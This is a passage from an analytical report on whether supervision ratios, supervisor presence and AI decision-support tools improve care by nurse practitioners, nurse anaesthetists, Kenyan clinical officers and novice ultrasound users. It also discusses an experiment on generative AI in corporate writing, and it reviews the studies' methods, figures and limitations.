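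Chan and Chen say nurse practitioners outperformed doctors in 38% of pairs, but they measured performance by spending, not health. A clinician could do well on this measure partly by ordering too few tests, as long as the patients did not return to hospital within a month.

The overlap is still a reason to base supervision on risk rather than on job title alone. A cap of four nurse practitioners per doctor treats the best and worst nurse practitioners alike, and it leaves the least capable doctors unsupervised.

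It is hard to tell a good nurse practitioner from a weaker one by their patients' outcomes. A nurse practitioner with an average rate of preventable hospitalisations would see about 12 or 13 in every 1,000 patients, and one who is 20% worse would see 15. Chance alone commonly moves the count by three or four in either direction, so a supervisor could look at 1,000 outcomes and still not know which of the two she had. She would learn more from reading the notes, but that takes much longer.

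The VHA's hospitals do not seem to have solved this problem either. Within each profession, the more productive clinicians were neither better paid nor more likely to get the difficult patients. Experience is also an imperfect guide. The gap between the professions in length of stay was smaller among clinicians who had seen more patients, but the gap in preventable hospitalisations was not.

### What came with the nurses

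In most of the trials, nurses had a good deal of support. In CIPRA-SA, nurses and doctors received similar training, and experienced clinicians were on call throughout to answer questions, according to Pambazuka News' *South Africa* (2010). STRETCH gave nurses at least four training sessions and step-by-step guidelines. *Task shifting and integration of HIV care into primary care* adds that the programme changed the regulations on prescribing, set up local management teams and introduced the new tasks in phases. A group of 24 doctors supported the 103 nurses who could prescribe. The doctors handled patients who didn't meet the criteria, and only doctors could change a prescription or use second-line drugs.

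The primary care trials were similar. *The impact of physician–nurse task shifting in primary care* (Martínez-González, Tandjung and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 12 trials with 22,617 patients, in which most of the nurses were nurse practitioners who followed structured protocols. In many of the trials that Laurant and colleagues reviewed, the nurse could ask a doctor for advice.

These trials therefore don't show that supervision or credentials are unnecessary. The nurses usually had some supervision, and Laurant and colleagues included only registered nurses. In Sierra Leone, the non-physicians who performed caesareans had two years of work experience before a two-year surgical course. The trials don't justify an employer putting an untrained assistant in the nurse's place, because the workers they studied were trained.

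Even the emergency departments are an imperfect test of working without doctors. Nurse practitioners there had no legal supervisor, but the VHA requires at least one physician on duty at all times. A nurse practitioner working alone in a rural clinic has the same legal independence but no physician on site.

A trial could separate the effects of the protocol and the doctor by randomly assigning nurses to four groups: protocol and a doctor to call, protocol only, doctor only, and neither. If nurses with only the protocol did as well as those with both, hospitals could save the doctor's time. Without such a trial, a health service that wants the same results has to copy every part of the arrangement, including parts that may have no effect.

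South Africa changed its guidelines in 2010 to let nurses start and manage HIV treatment nationally. *Treatment Outcomes and Costs of Providing Antiretroviral Therapy* compares early results at one primary care clinic with those at a hospital's HIV clinic. After a year, 76.5% of the primary care patients were alive and still in care, against 74.2% at the hospital. The cost per patient alive and in care was $238 at the primary care clinic, against $428 at the hospital. However, the two sites differed in more than who wrote the prescriptions.

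Fairall and colleagues had warned that the national programme could do worse than their trial if nurses got less support. *Editorial* describes a later survey of 77 nurses in the Western Cape who were authorised to prescribe. Many nurses declined to take part, so the answers may not be typical. Of the 77, 36 had only limited contact with a doctor or clinical mentor: 19 once a week, 14 once a month, and three once a year.

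## Whether closer supervision and lower ratios improve results

A hospital can strengthen supervision by giving each supervisor fewer people to oversee, having supervisors spend more time in the room, or choosing better supervisors. A staffing ratio controls only the number of people each supervisor oversees. The best evidence on whether that number affects patients comes from anaesthesia, where American hospitals record who was responsible for each patient and when.

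### Anaesthesiologists covering several operations

Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality*, studied whether patients did worse when their anaesthesiologist was covering other operations at the same time. They looked at major operations other than heart surgery at 23 American hospitals between 2010 and 2017. *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload*, an article from the researchers' own University of Michigan, explains that another clinician stays with each patient throughout. In most of these operations that clinician was a nurse anaesthetist, and trainee doctors had little part.

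Anaesthesiologists sign in when they take on an operation and sign out when they leave it. Burns and colleagues used these times to count how many operations each anaesthesiologist was covering at any moment, then averaged the count over the length of each patient's operation. If an operation lasts two hours, and the anaesthesiologist covers four operations for the first half-hour and two for the remaining hour and a half, that patient's ratio is (4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1.5) ÷ 2, or 2.5.

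After researchers matched similar patients, the four groups contained 578,815 in total. In the smallest group, each of the 48,555 patients had an anaesthesiologist to themselves. The table shows the other three groups. A bad outcome means death within 30 days, a serious bleed or infection, or a major complication of the heart, lungs, digestive system or urinary system.

| Average number of operations covered | Patients | Bad outcomes | Extra bad outcomes compared with the first row |
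|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% | |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% | 1 in about 530 operations |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% | 1 in about 145 operations |

The last figure comes from the 0.69-percentage-point gap between the busiest group and the first row (1 ÷ 0.0069 is about 145). It holds only if the extra operations caused the difference. The confidence interval for the odds ratio, 1.09 to 1.21, corresponds to a range of about one in 230 to one in 100.

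At a hospital with 24 theatres and 12,000 major operations a year, the study implies that having each anaesthesiologist cover four theatres instead of two would cause roughly 80 more bad outcomes annually, or about 14 for each of the six anaesthesiologist posts cut. Some of those patients would die and others would have a treatable infection, but the combined figure doesn't show how many of each.

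Most of the difference comes from going from two or three operations to three or four, which adds 0.50 points, compared with 0.19 for the step before. This fits the idea that clashes between patients' needs increase faster than the number of patients. It also suggests that a cap of three would remove about 70% of the extra risk that patients in the busiest group face, at a lower cost than a cap of two. None of these anaesthesiologists averaged more than four operations, which is also Medicare's limit for full payment, so the study can't show what happens at five, or with the eight physician assistants that California allows.

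### What matching can't remove

To match patients, researchers use the records to estimate each patient's chance of being in each staffing group, then compare patients with similar chances. This accounts for recorded differences, such as age, illness, type of operation and hospital, but not for unrecorded ones.

Some unrecorded differences between patients would make high ratios look less harmful than they are. An anaesthesiologist who thinks a patient looks frail may refuse to cover three other rooms during the operation, even if the patient's notes look like everyone else's. Sachin Kheterpal, one of the researchers, told the University of Michigan that anaesthesiologists have long wanted to reserve four-room coverage for "situations where we think it's safe". If hospitals do this, the busiest group contains the safest patients, and the true effect is larger than one in 145.

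Other differences would exaggerate the effect of higher ratios. A hospital may stretch its anaesthesiologists on days when many staff are off sick, and the wards may be short of nurses on the same days. A patient could then get an infection or a bleed that nobody notices in time, days after the operation. Matching patients by hospital doesn't solve this, because staffing within a hospital varies from day to day.

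Lynde, Mlaver and colleagues (2023), in *Comment on Impact of the Percentage of Overlapping Surgery on Patient Outcomes*, raised a different problem with a similar study of surgeons responsible for overlapping operations. Nobody knew how difficult the overlapping work was or how experienced the people doing it were. Burns and colleagues matched patients, operations and hospitals, but they didn't match clinicians' experience either. At a ratio of 3.5, the nurses could all have 20 years' practice or could all have qualified last month, and the risk is unlikely to be the same.

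Kheterpal says other researchers need to repeat the study, but no later study of this size appears to have done so. A small increase in risk at three or four operations seems likely, but one in 145 is a rough estimate of that increase.

### How often patients need the same doctor at once

If high ratios harm patients, the obvious mechanism is that two patients need the same anaesthesiologist at once. Epstein and Dexter (2012), in *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts*, measured how often this happens, using a year of records from 24 theatres at a hospital in Philadelphia. They listed the stages that need an anaesthesiologist in the room, such as putting a patient to sleep or turning him onto his front, and dangerous episodes, such as blood oxygen below 90% for two minutes. They then counted how many patients were in one of these states at the same time.

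With one anaesthesiologist for every two theatres, the hospital would have twelve. Epstein and Dexter counted a lapse whenever more than twelve patients needed one at the same time for at least five minutes, and found that lapses would have occurred on 35% of days. Most would have come before 8 a.m., when the day's first operations start together. Lapses would have been much more common with one anaesthesiologist for every three theatres.

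Abouleish and Stead, of the American Society of Anesthesiologists' committee on practice management, replied that colleagues cover for each other and that an operation sometimes waits until an anaesthesiologist is free. The first point doesn't justify the ratio, because Epstein and Dexter had already assumed that any free anaesthesiologist could go to any theatre. The second point is stronger, because if the hospital makes the thirteenth patient wait, the clash delays his operation instead of putting him in danger. *Larger anesthesia practitioner per operating room ratios are needed* (2024), a review of this research, concludes that avoiding wasted theatre time takes more anaesthesia staff than protecting patients does. This may be why clashes are so common in Philadelphia while the extra harm in the larger study is small.

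Emergencies made up only about 15% of the time when patients needed an anaesthesiologist. The rest was planned work, so a hospital could stagger the first operations or bring in an extra anaesthesiologist for the first hour. Epstein and Dexter cite a French simulation in which one unassigned anaesthesiologist, free to go wherever needed, greatly reduced the lapses. Staggering is slow, though, because the first patients took an average of 22 minutes from entering the theatre until the surgical team could begin preparing them. If one anaesthesiologist started four patients in turn, the last would begin more than an hour after the first.

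An anaesthesiologist supervising three operations with staggered starts might be present at more of the important moments than one supervising two that start together. A doctor who supervises nurse practitioners in several clinics has less control over when she is needed, because she can't schedule the cases they will find difficult.

### More time in the room

Kathleen Finn, Christiana Iyasere and colleagues tested the effect of a supervisor's presence in a randomised trial at Massachusetts General Hospital in 2015 and 2016. The people supervised were residents, who already have medical degrees. 2 Minute Medicine's *Increased attending supervision may not reduce medical errors* describes how the trial varied the supervision given by 22 attending physicians, the senior doctors responsible for the patients. Each spent two weeks joining the residents' rounds on patients already in the hospital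 and two weeks away from those rounds but available.

The researchers found 91.1 medical errors per 1,000 patient-days when the attendings joined the rounds and 107.6 when they didn't. On a ward with 20 patients, this would be one fewer error every three days. But the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The confidence intervals for the two rates are compatible with anything from about a third fewer errors to about a tenth more. In Physician's Weekly's *Effects of increased inpatient attending physician supervision*, Finn said that deaths, transfers to intensive care and length of stay didn't differ significantly either.

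People who want less supervision sometimes read too much into the trial. It did not show that the attendings' presence on rounds prevented errors, but it did not rule that out either. The comparison group also had plenty of supervision. In the two weeks when attendings missed the rounds, they still discussed these patients with the residents and examined them separately. The trial tested whether a doctor who already sees every patient should also join the team's rounds, so it doesn't show whether a nurse practitioner's patients would be safer if her supervisor started opening charts that he now ignores.

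The attendings' presence did change how the trainees took part. The teams spent 202 minutes discussing these patients either way, but first-year trainees, called interns, spoke for 55 minutes with an attending present and 64 minutes without one. With an attending on the round, 55% of interns felt efficient and 72% felt autonomous, compared with 73% and 91% without one. If interns learn less when they speak less, closer supervision could make patients slightly safer now but leave the interns slightly less capable as doctors later, though two weeks is too short to find out.

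The attendings thought care was better when they joined the rounds, according to 2 Minute Medicine. They may have been right, since the error rate was lower. But they were judging their own contribution, and a regulator who asks supervisors whether their supervision works should expect them to say yes.

A supervisor's presence also doesn't make a novice as reliable as an expert. *Primary anesthesia provider characteristics and risk factors for intraoperative medication errors* examined one hospital where staff reported drug errors in about 0.1% of operations. Interns and residents working under an attending anaesthesiologist had markedly more of these errors than attendings who gave the anaesthetic themselves, although no patient suffered permanent harm. This comparison can't show whether the trainees would have made even more errors unsupervised.

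The supervisors in Finn's trial worked in the same hospital as their patients. Medicare now accepts a doctor on a screen as direct supervision for most services, but that doctor can't examine a patient's abdomen. Piquette, Mylopoulos and LeBlanc (2012), in *Effects of levels of clinical supervision during simulated ICU scenarios*, came closer to comparing on-site and distant supervision. They randomly assigned 54 intensive care residents to handle a simulated emergency with a more senior doctor in the room, immediately available, or at a distance, then analysed recordings of the doctors' conversations in person and by telephone. The study can show how a supervisor and trainee share the work, but because it involved no real patients, it can't show whether distant supervision leads to more deaths. It also can't show what a video link adds to a telephone call.

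### States that stopped requiring supervision

Medicare used to pay for a nurse anaesthetist's work only if a physician supervised it. Since 2001, governors have been able to opt their states out of this requirement. *No Harm Found When Nurse Anesthetists Work Without Supervision By Physicians* (Dulisse and Cromwell, 2010) compared the fourteen states that had opted out by 2005 with the rest of the country. It used Medicare claims for 481,440 hospital stays between 1999 and 2005, and adjusted for patients' age, sex and race and for the complexity of the anaesthetic.

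In the states that opted out of Medicare's supervision requirement, death rates did not change significantly afterwards, and complications among the patients of nurses working without an anaesthesiologist stayed almost the same. Dulisse and Cromwell recommended that Medicare drop the requirement in every state.

But opting out seems to have changed very little in the operating theatre. In the states that opted out, the share of operations in which nurses worked without an anaesthesiologist rose from 17.6% in 1999 to 22.5% in 2005. In the states that kept the requirement, it rose from 7.0% to 12.0%, also an increase of about five percentage points. A study can measure the effects of ending supervision only if supervision ended somewhere, and these figures don't show that it did.

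Dulisse and Cromwell acknowledge that opting out of the supervision requirement need not change practice, but they argue that if outcomes stay the same, the requirement is unnecessary anyway. That is a reasonable case against the formal requirement, and their description of the old rule strengthens it. The supervising physician could be the surgeon, and surgeons "largely defer to anesthetists" during the operation. When a nurse's only supervisor was the operating surgeon, the rule may have required little more than nominal supervision. It would not be surprising if patients did just as well without it, but that would not show whether they benefit from having an anaesthesiologist attend every induction.

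State law has also limited the effect of opting out. KevinMD's *Opt out states and physician led anesthesia care explained* (2026), which makes the anaesthesiologists' case, notes that nearly all states have their own rules on supervising or overseeing nurse anaesthetists. Opting out of Medicare's requirement leaves those rules in place. Even so, the governors of Vermont and Ohio opted out in July 2026, bringing the total to 27 states, according to Becker's ASC's *The 27 states where CRNAs don’t need physician supervision*.

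The relevant sample is also smaller than it looks. The fourteen states contributed only about 27,000 stays after they opted out, and nurses worked without an anaesthesiologist in perhaps 6,000 of those. If about 2% of these patients died, there were roughly 125 deaths. With so few deaths, chance could hide an increase of about a fifth in the death rate, which is larger than the effect Burns and colleagues found on deaths and complications combined.

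Alexander Hannenberg, then president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists, also objected in Becker's ASC's *ASA President Offers 6 Observations on Study of CRNAs* that the claims exaggerate how often nurses work independently, because hospitals overuse the billing code for a nurse without medical direction. *Anesthesiologists Are Affiliated with Many Hospitals Only Reporting Anesthesia Claims* later supported this objection. It found 538 hospitals that used only this code in a sample of Medicare claims from 2013, and 47.5% of them had anaesthesiologists. If some nurses who appeared to be working alone could call on an anaesthesiologist nearby, the claims would understate any harm from working without one.

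Hannenberg also complained that the study doesn't separate anaesthetic complications from surgical ones. He is right, but the study that found harm from high ratios has the same weakness.

Each side's research also tends to come from people with something at stake. The nurse anaesthetists' professional association, AANA, paid for Dulisse and Cromwell's study, though the two economists took full responsibility for the analysis. Burns and Kheterpal work in a department of anaesthesiology, and anaesthesiologists gain if hospitals need more of them. AANA also cites a 2016 study that found no difference in complications between nurses alone, anaesthesiologists alone and teams. The American Society of Anesthesiologists prefers a review for the Department of Veterans Affairs, which it quotes in its *MFTM Research Summary February 2021 Update* (2021). The reviewers rated the evidence for letting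 nurse anaesthetists practise independently as "insufficient" and at "high risk of bias". The society uses this rating as a reason for keeping physicians in charge, though it doesn't establish that independent practice is dangerous.

### Pharmacy technicians

Broughel and Yatsyshina found almost no research on whether limiting the number of pharmacy technicians per pharmacist protects anyone. Without that evidence, state regulators have moved in opposite directions. Washington State abolished its limit after a commission there called ratios based only on the type of pharmacy "arbitrary." Iowa had no limit in 2020, but its pharmacy board was proposing a maximum of two technicians per pharmacist.

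Kansas raised its limit from two technicians to four in January 2020, while neighbouring Nebraska kept a limit of three and Missouri had none. Researchers could compare dispensing errors in the three states before and after the change, if pharmacies recorded errors in the same way. The pandemic would complicate the comparison because it began soon afterwards and changed how pharmacies worked.

### Good and bad supervisors

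Supervision ratios and attendance records don't measure what a supervisor does while in the room. Two anaesthesiologists can cover the same number of rooms and spend the same time in each, but one may ask the nurse what worries her about the next patient while the other signs the form and looks at his phone.

A department can get some evidence about its supervisors by asking the people who work with them. *Patient and Operational Factors Do Not Substantively Affect the Annual Departmental Quality* (2024) analysed eight years of one department's evaluations of anaesthesiologists' supervision and nurse anaesthetists' work habits. The type of patient and operation hardly affected the scores. An anaesthesiologist with a low score therefore can't easily blame a run of difficult patients, and a hospital can compare supervisors without complicated adjustments. The study doesn't establish that patients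 do better under supervisors with high scores, since nurses might give high scores to a doctor who is pleasant and rarely questions them.

If a hospital can afford either one more anaesthesiologist or retraining for its weakest supervisors, the research on ratios gives some reason to hire, especially if each anaesthesiologist now covers four theatres. If each covers two, there is less evidence for going lower, and the hospital may gain more by changing its timetable so that anaesthesiologists can attend each induction. Retraining might do more good than either, but nobody can yet quantify its effect as Burns and colleagues did for the number of rooms. Regulators face the same difficulty and may end up writing rules about the number of supervisees because they can count it.

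## Whether AI supplies the expertise that less-credentialed workers lack

Where there are too few supervisors, AI might give less-credentialed workers some of the knowledge a supervisor would have provided. Researchers have tested this twice at Penda Health, a chain of 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in clinical medicine, treat most of Penda's patients. Officers in Kenya often have no senior colleague to consult, because sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, is 3.9.

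In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes seeing a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold. Penda's AI tool, AI Consult, flagged the fast heart rate in her notes and prompted her to check his heart. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says she would have sent him home without the alert.

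### How AI Consult checks a visit

AI Consult runs inside the software in which officers write their notes, and both studies used it with OpenAI's GPT-4o language model. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. Whenever an officer finishes typing in an important box, such as the symptoms, the diagnosis or the prescriptions, the software sends the model the notes so far and a summary of the relevant treatment guidelines. The model returns one of three colours, usually within a few seconds. Green means it found no problem. Yellow means a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. Red brings up a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though she can still keep her decision.

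Penda settled on this design after some failures. An earlier version gave advice only when officers asked for it, and they used it in about 60% of visits. Penda also tried checking the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. When the model gave red warnings too readily, officers began to ignore them.

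### Fewer errors in the notes

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues had 108 doctors judge the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which officers had the tool. From March onwards, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

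Errors remained common even with the tool. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. These rates are rough because the doctors often disagreed. When two of them rated the same treatment on a five-point scale, their scores were within one point only 67% of the time.

In its first month, the tool reduced errors in taking the patient's history and ordering tests but had no clear effect on diagnosis or treatment. Officers who had it made only 4% fewer treatment errors, a difference that could easily be chance. They left at least one red warning unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits. The rate was about the same for officers without the tool, for whom the software recorded warnings but did not show them. Penda then appointed respected colleagues as coaches and told officers how they compared with others. It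 also asked them to write their notes during the visit, because some patients had been collecting their medicine before the officer typed the prescription. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to about 20% among officers with the tool but stayed at about 40% among those without it.

Penda had also fixed a fault that made the software slow, so the coaching may not explain all of the improvement. Still, diagnosis and treatment clearly improved only once someone was watching how the officers used the tool and talking to them about it, which is a form of supervision.

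In one case from the first month, the tool's advice did not reach the patient. An infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died after a visit in which the tool produced several red warnings recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Warnings did not always appear on screen at that stage, and Penda could not determine whether the officer saw these.

The officers also seem to have learned from the tool. The share of visits in which their first attempt produced a red warning fell from 45% to 35%, but hardly changed among officers without the tool. Visits took longer with the tool, a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose officer had the tool said they weren't feeling better, against 4.3% of the others. This difference could also be chance, and about 60% of patients did not answer. OpenAI paid for the study, and its staff wrote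 it with Penda's staff.

### A randomised trial of patients' results

Agweyu and colleagues then ran a trial to test whether patients did better with AI Consult. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient returned with the same symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. The Gates Foundation paid for this trial.

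Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, Agweyu and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.77 (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The best estimate is that the tool cut the odds of failure by 23%, but the data are also compatible with no effect or a slight increase.

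The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups of patients were spread differently across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic saw 23% of the patients in the AI group but 9% of the others, while the Pipeline clinic saw 2% and 13%. For example, treatment might normally fail for 3% of patients at clinic A and 1% at clinic B, and the tool might cut both rates by a quarter, to 2.25% and 0.75%. If 80% of the AI group attended clinic A but only 30% of the other group did, the overall failure rate would be 1.95% with the tool and 1.6% without it, so the tool would look harmful even though it had helped at both clinics. Adjustment largely removes this problem by comparing patients who attended the same clinic.

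NPR reported the adjusted result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure doesn't show that the AI group had eight more failures than the other group before adjustment. The adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial had enough patients to detect a drop in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, but could easily miss a smaller improvement. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

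### Why better notes need not mean healthier patients

Six Kenyan family doctors reviewed notes from 2,000 of the trial's visits. Notes written with AI had about 70% higher odds of a better rating for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. This could be a real improvement in care and still have little effect on treatment failures within 14 days.

In both groups, about 98% of patients had no treatment failure, which leaves little room for improvement. Most had fevers or infections, and many of those clear up whatever the officer prescribes. An officer who gives antibiotics for a cold has made a treatment error, but the patient still recovers. Other mistakes take longer than two weeks to cause harm. If an officer misses high blood pressure, the patient may have a stroke ten years later. The boy with the heart defect might also have seemed well for two weeks.

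Patients' behaviour can also be misleading. In the 2025 study, only 7.9% of those who received inappropriate medicine sought care elsewhere afterwards, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medicine. Korom and colleagues think patients may have been happier when they got the drugs they expected.

A less encouraging explanation is that the notes improved more than the care. The software let officers copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so a note could contain a sensible plan that the officer never discussed with the patient. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear improvement in several narrower measures, including correct antibiotic use and the diagnosis of high blood pressure and of malnutrition in children. Officers with the tool did prescribe slightly cheaper antibiotics, which saved about 15 cents per patient, while the model cost four cents.

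The earlier study may also have reduced the difference between the groups. The trial began four days after that study ended, in nearly the same clinics, so some officers in the comparison group may already have used AI Consult. If they kept the habits they had learned, their patients also benefited from the tool.

### What officers did with good advice

The family doctors also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red warnings. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. But officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573, and not at all in 232. The doctors judged the officer's decision about the advice unjustified in 716 cases.

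Even if all 232 outright refusals were unjustified, they would account for less than a third of those 716 cases. In the other 484, the officer must have taken at least some of the advice, and in at least 289 of those, the officer took only part of it. For example, an officer might order the blood test that the model recommended but still prescribe the antibiotic it had flagged.

Some of these officers may have had good reasons. Unlike the reviewing doctors, they had seen the patient, and a patient may refuse a test or be unable to pay for it without the officer writing this down. In the 2025 study, one officer complained of red warnings for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything. Njeri says the advice is seldom wrong but helps her only about half the time, and an officer who sees six patients an hour may start to skim it. These reasons probably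 explain some of the 716 cases, but probably not most.

A supervisor therefore can't judge an officer's work by the accuracy of her software. These officers failed to use good advice more often than they accepted bad advice, the error people often worry about. Agweyu and colleagues offered no extra incentives to use the tool, so the officers' behaviour is probably close to what would happen in a clinic that installed the software and did nothing more to encourage its use.

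The warnings could still make supervision more effective, because they don't depend on the officer having doubts. If the software sent unresolved red warnings to a supervisor, the supervisor would hear about cases that a confident officer would never escalate. But this would create a lot of work. Penda has more than 1,000 visits a day, and if 20% still ended with an unresolved red warning, about 200 cases a day would go to a supervisor, which would take ten hours at three minutes each.

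The supervisor would also have to check some visits that had no warning. In the 2025 study, the reviewing doctors found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits where the model's last response on the diagnosis was red, but also in 21% of those where it was green. For treatment, the figures were 68% and 34%. Errors in ordering tests were about equally common under all three colours, so the colours did not help identify them.

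Supervisors could also use the warnings to find officers who need help. After coaching, the 10% of officers who responded best left almost no red warnings unresolved, but those who responded worst got worse again near the end of the study. With around 400 visits per officer, a rate of 20% would typically vary by chance by only about two points either way, so a supervisor could spot a persistent problem within weeks. But if officers know their supervisor is counting red warnings, some may reword their notes until the warning disappears, without changing the treatment.

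### Ultrasound by people who have never done it

AI has brought beginners closer to expert performance on narrower tasks, which leave the worker less to decide. One example is lung ultrasound, which helps doctors find out why a patient is breathless. The software shows the user where to put the probe, rates the image as it changes, and records it once it is good enough.

In *Artificial Intelligence-Guided Lung Ultrasound by Nonexperts* (Baloescu, Bailitz and colleagues, 2025), 176 patients each had two scans, one by a health worker using AI software and one by an expert without it. A panel of experts judged 98.3% of the AI-guided scans good enough for diagnosis, 1.7 percentage points more than for the scans done by experts without it. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.6 points worse to 5.0 points better, so the difference could be due to chance.

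"Nonexperts" is slightly inaccurate, because doctors with experience of lung ultrasound did 38 of the 176 AI-guided scans. The supplement by Baloescu and colleagues shows that nurses did 82, medical assistants did 30, and a phlebotomist (who draws blood) and a pharmacy technician did the other 26. Only three AI-guided scans were inadequate. Even if the workers who weren't doctors did all three, 135 of their 138 scans (98%) were good enough. Each of those workers had heard a half-hour presentation and had two and a half hours of supervised practice.

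The study tested their ability to take the images but not to interpret them. Scanning suits delegation well because a medical assistant can do it and a doctor elsewhere can review the same images an expert would have produced. A doctor who supervises Penda's officers from their notes has less information, because she can't consider a symptom that an officer failed to write down.

AI can also help with interpretation. *Advances in bedside imaging*, a review of lung ultrasound, describes a study in which an AI tool raised nonexperts' accuracy from 68.1% to 93.4%. The researchers tested the tool mainly on patients with severe dengue or sepsis, so it might do worse on a more varied group.

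Pregnancy dating requires even less skill from the worker. A beginner moves a cheap handheld probe across the woman's abdomen in a set pattern, and the software estimates how far along the pregnancy is. The beginner doesn't have to find anything in the image. According to AuntMinnie's *AI-powered ultrasound tool aids novices in obstetric imaging*, Jeffrey Stringer and colleagues tested this with 400 women in Zambia and North Carolina, using novices with one day's training. Between 14 and 27 weeks of pregnancy, the novices' estimates were off by an average of 3.2 days, compared with 3.0 for experts using much better machines. The novices were within a week of the right date 90.7% of the time, and the experts 92.5%.

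AuntMinnie's *AI ultrasound model accurately estimates gestational age* reports that a later study by Google researchers also found that software could date pregnancies from novices' scans about as well as the standard method, both in the United States and in Africa. Another team plans to test a similar system with midwives and 969 women in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa, according to *Prospective accuracy study on an artificial intelligence-based ultrasound system*. Testing midwives is more useful than testing researchers' recruits, because midwives would do the scans.

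These results fit Autor and Thompson's argument that the hardest remaining task determines who can do a job. The software estimates how far along the pregnancy is, so the hardest task left is moving the probe correctly. But a clinic still needs someone who knows what to do when a pregnancy goes wrong. An editorial published with Stringer's study called such tools "far from a silver bullet" without trained staff, basic medicines and a way to refer women with complications.

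A task can be narrow and still be too hard for beginners. Heart ultrasound also involves following instructions on where to move the probe, and an early study was very encouraging. Eight nurses with no ultrasound experience scanned 240 patients, and experts found 98.8% of the scans adequate for judging the size and pumping of the heart's main chamber and checking for fluid around the heart. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, points out that the study measured whether the images were adequate, not whether anyone reached the right diagnosis.

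Results were much worse in rural Australia. *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound* (Wright, Soh and colleagues, 2026) reports on 181 patients scanned by nurses, Aboriginal health workers and two doctors using software from the same company. None of the staff had done heart ultrasound before. They got adequate pictures from beside the breastbone in 72% of patients, from near the tip of the heart in 55%, and from both positions in only 45% (81 patients).

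The Australian researchers graded each view, which may be a stricter test than asking whether a whole scan could answer a few simple questions. The staff also worked far from the specialists who might have helped them. Wright and colleagues recommend using the software when no sonographer is available, rather than routinely giving the task to nonexperts. They found that scans were more often complete once a user had done ten scans, and when a doctor held the probe. But those results disappeared when they adjusted for differences between the ten users, so it isn't clear whether practice or medical training helped.

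### Marketing specialists and programmers at IG

An experiment at IG, a British online trading company, tested how much a worker already needs to know. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, asked employees to outline an article for the company's website and then write it. The participants were 12 web analysts who regularly wrote such articles, 26 marketing specialists who didn't, and 40 technologists, such as programmers and data scientists (Rand, 2026, *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*). The researchers randomly chose who could use IG's own AI tool.

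IG staff graded the results from 1 to 5. The table uses the averages in Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026).

| Group | Outline without AI | Outline with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technologists | 3.02 | 4.05 | About 3.4 |

With AI, all three groups produced outlines of similar quality, and the marketing specialists also wrote articles about as well as the web analysts. The technologists did not, and their articles were no better with AI than without it. (One of their averages was 3.38 and the other 3.42, and Rand and Harvard Business Review disagree about which is which.)

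The claim that marketing specialists matched the writers needs some caution. There were only twelve writers, split between those with AI and those without, so a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed. The finding that technologists did not improve is better supported, since there were more of them.

Interviews reported in *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) suggest why the technologists did badly. Some preferred plain technical writing, so they shortened the AI's drafts too much and removed lines that invited readers to act. One data scientist admitted, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'" Others pasted in the AI's text unchanged. The marketing specialists had never written such an article either, but they knew what a good one looked like and could tell which parts of the draft to keep.

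A paralegal could make the same mistake with an AI-drafted lease. She might delete a sentence that looks repetitive without realising that it protects the client if the landlord goes bankrupt, making the lease less safe than the AI's original draft. A supervisor who saw only the final version might not notice, because it would not show the deletion.

Writing an article took an average of 22 minutes with AI and 87 without. If the technologists saved as much time as everyone else, they could produce four mediocre articles in the time one used to take, and an editor would have four times as many to fix. A law firm or clinic that gives AI to people without the relevant background could create the same problem for its supervisors.

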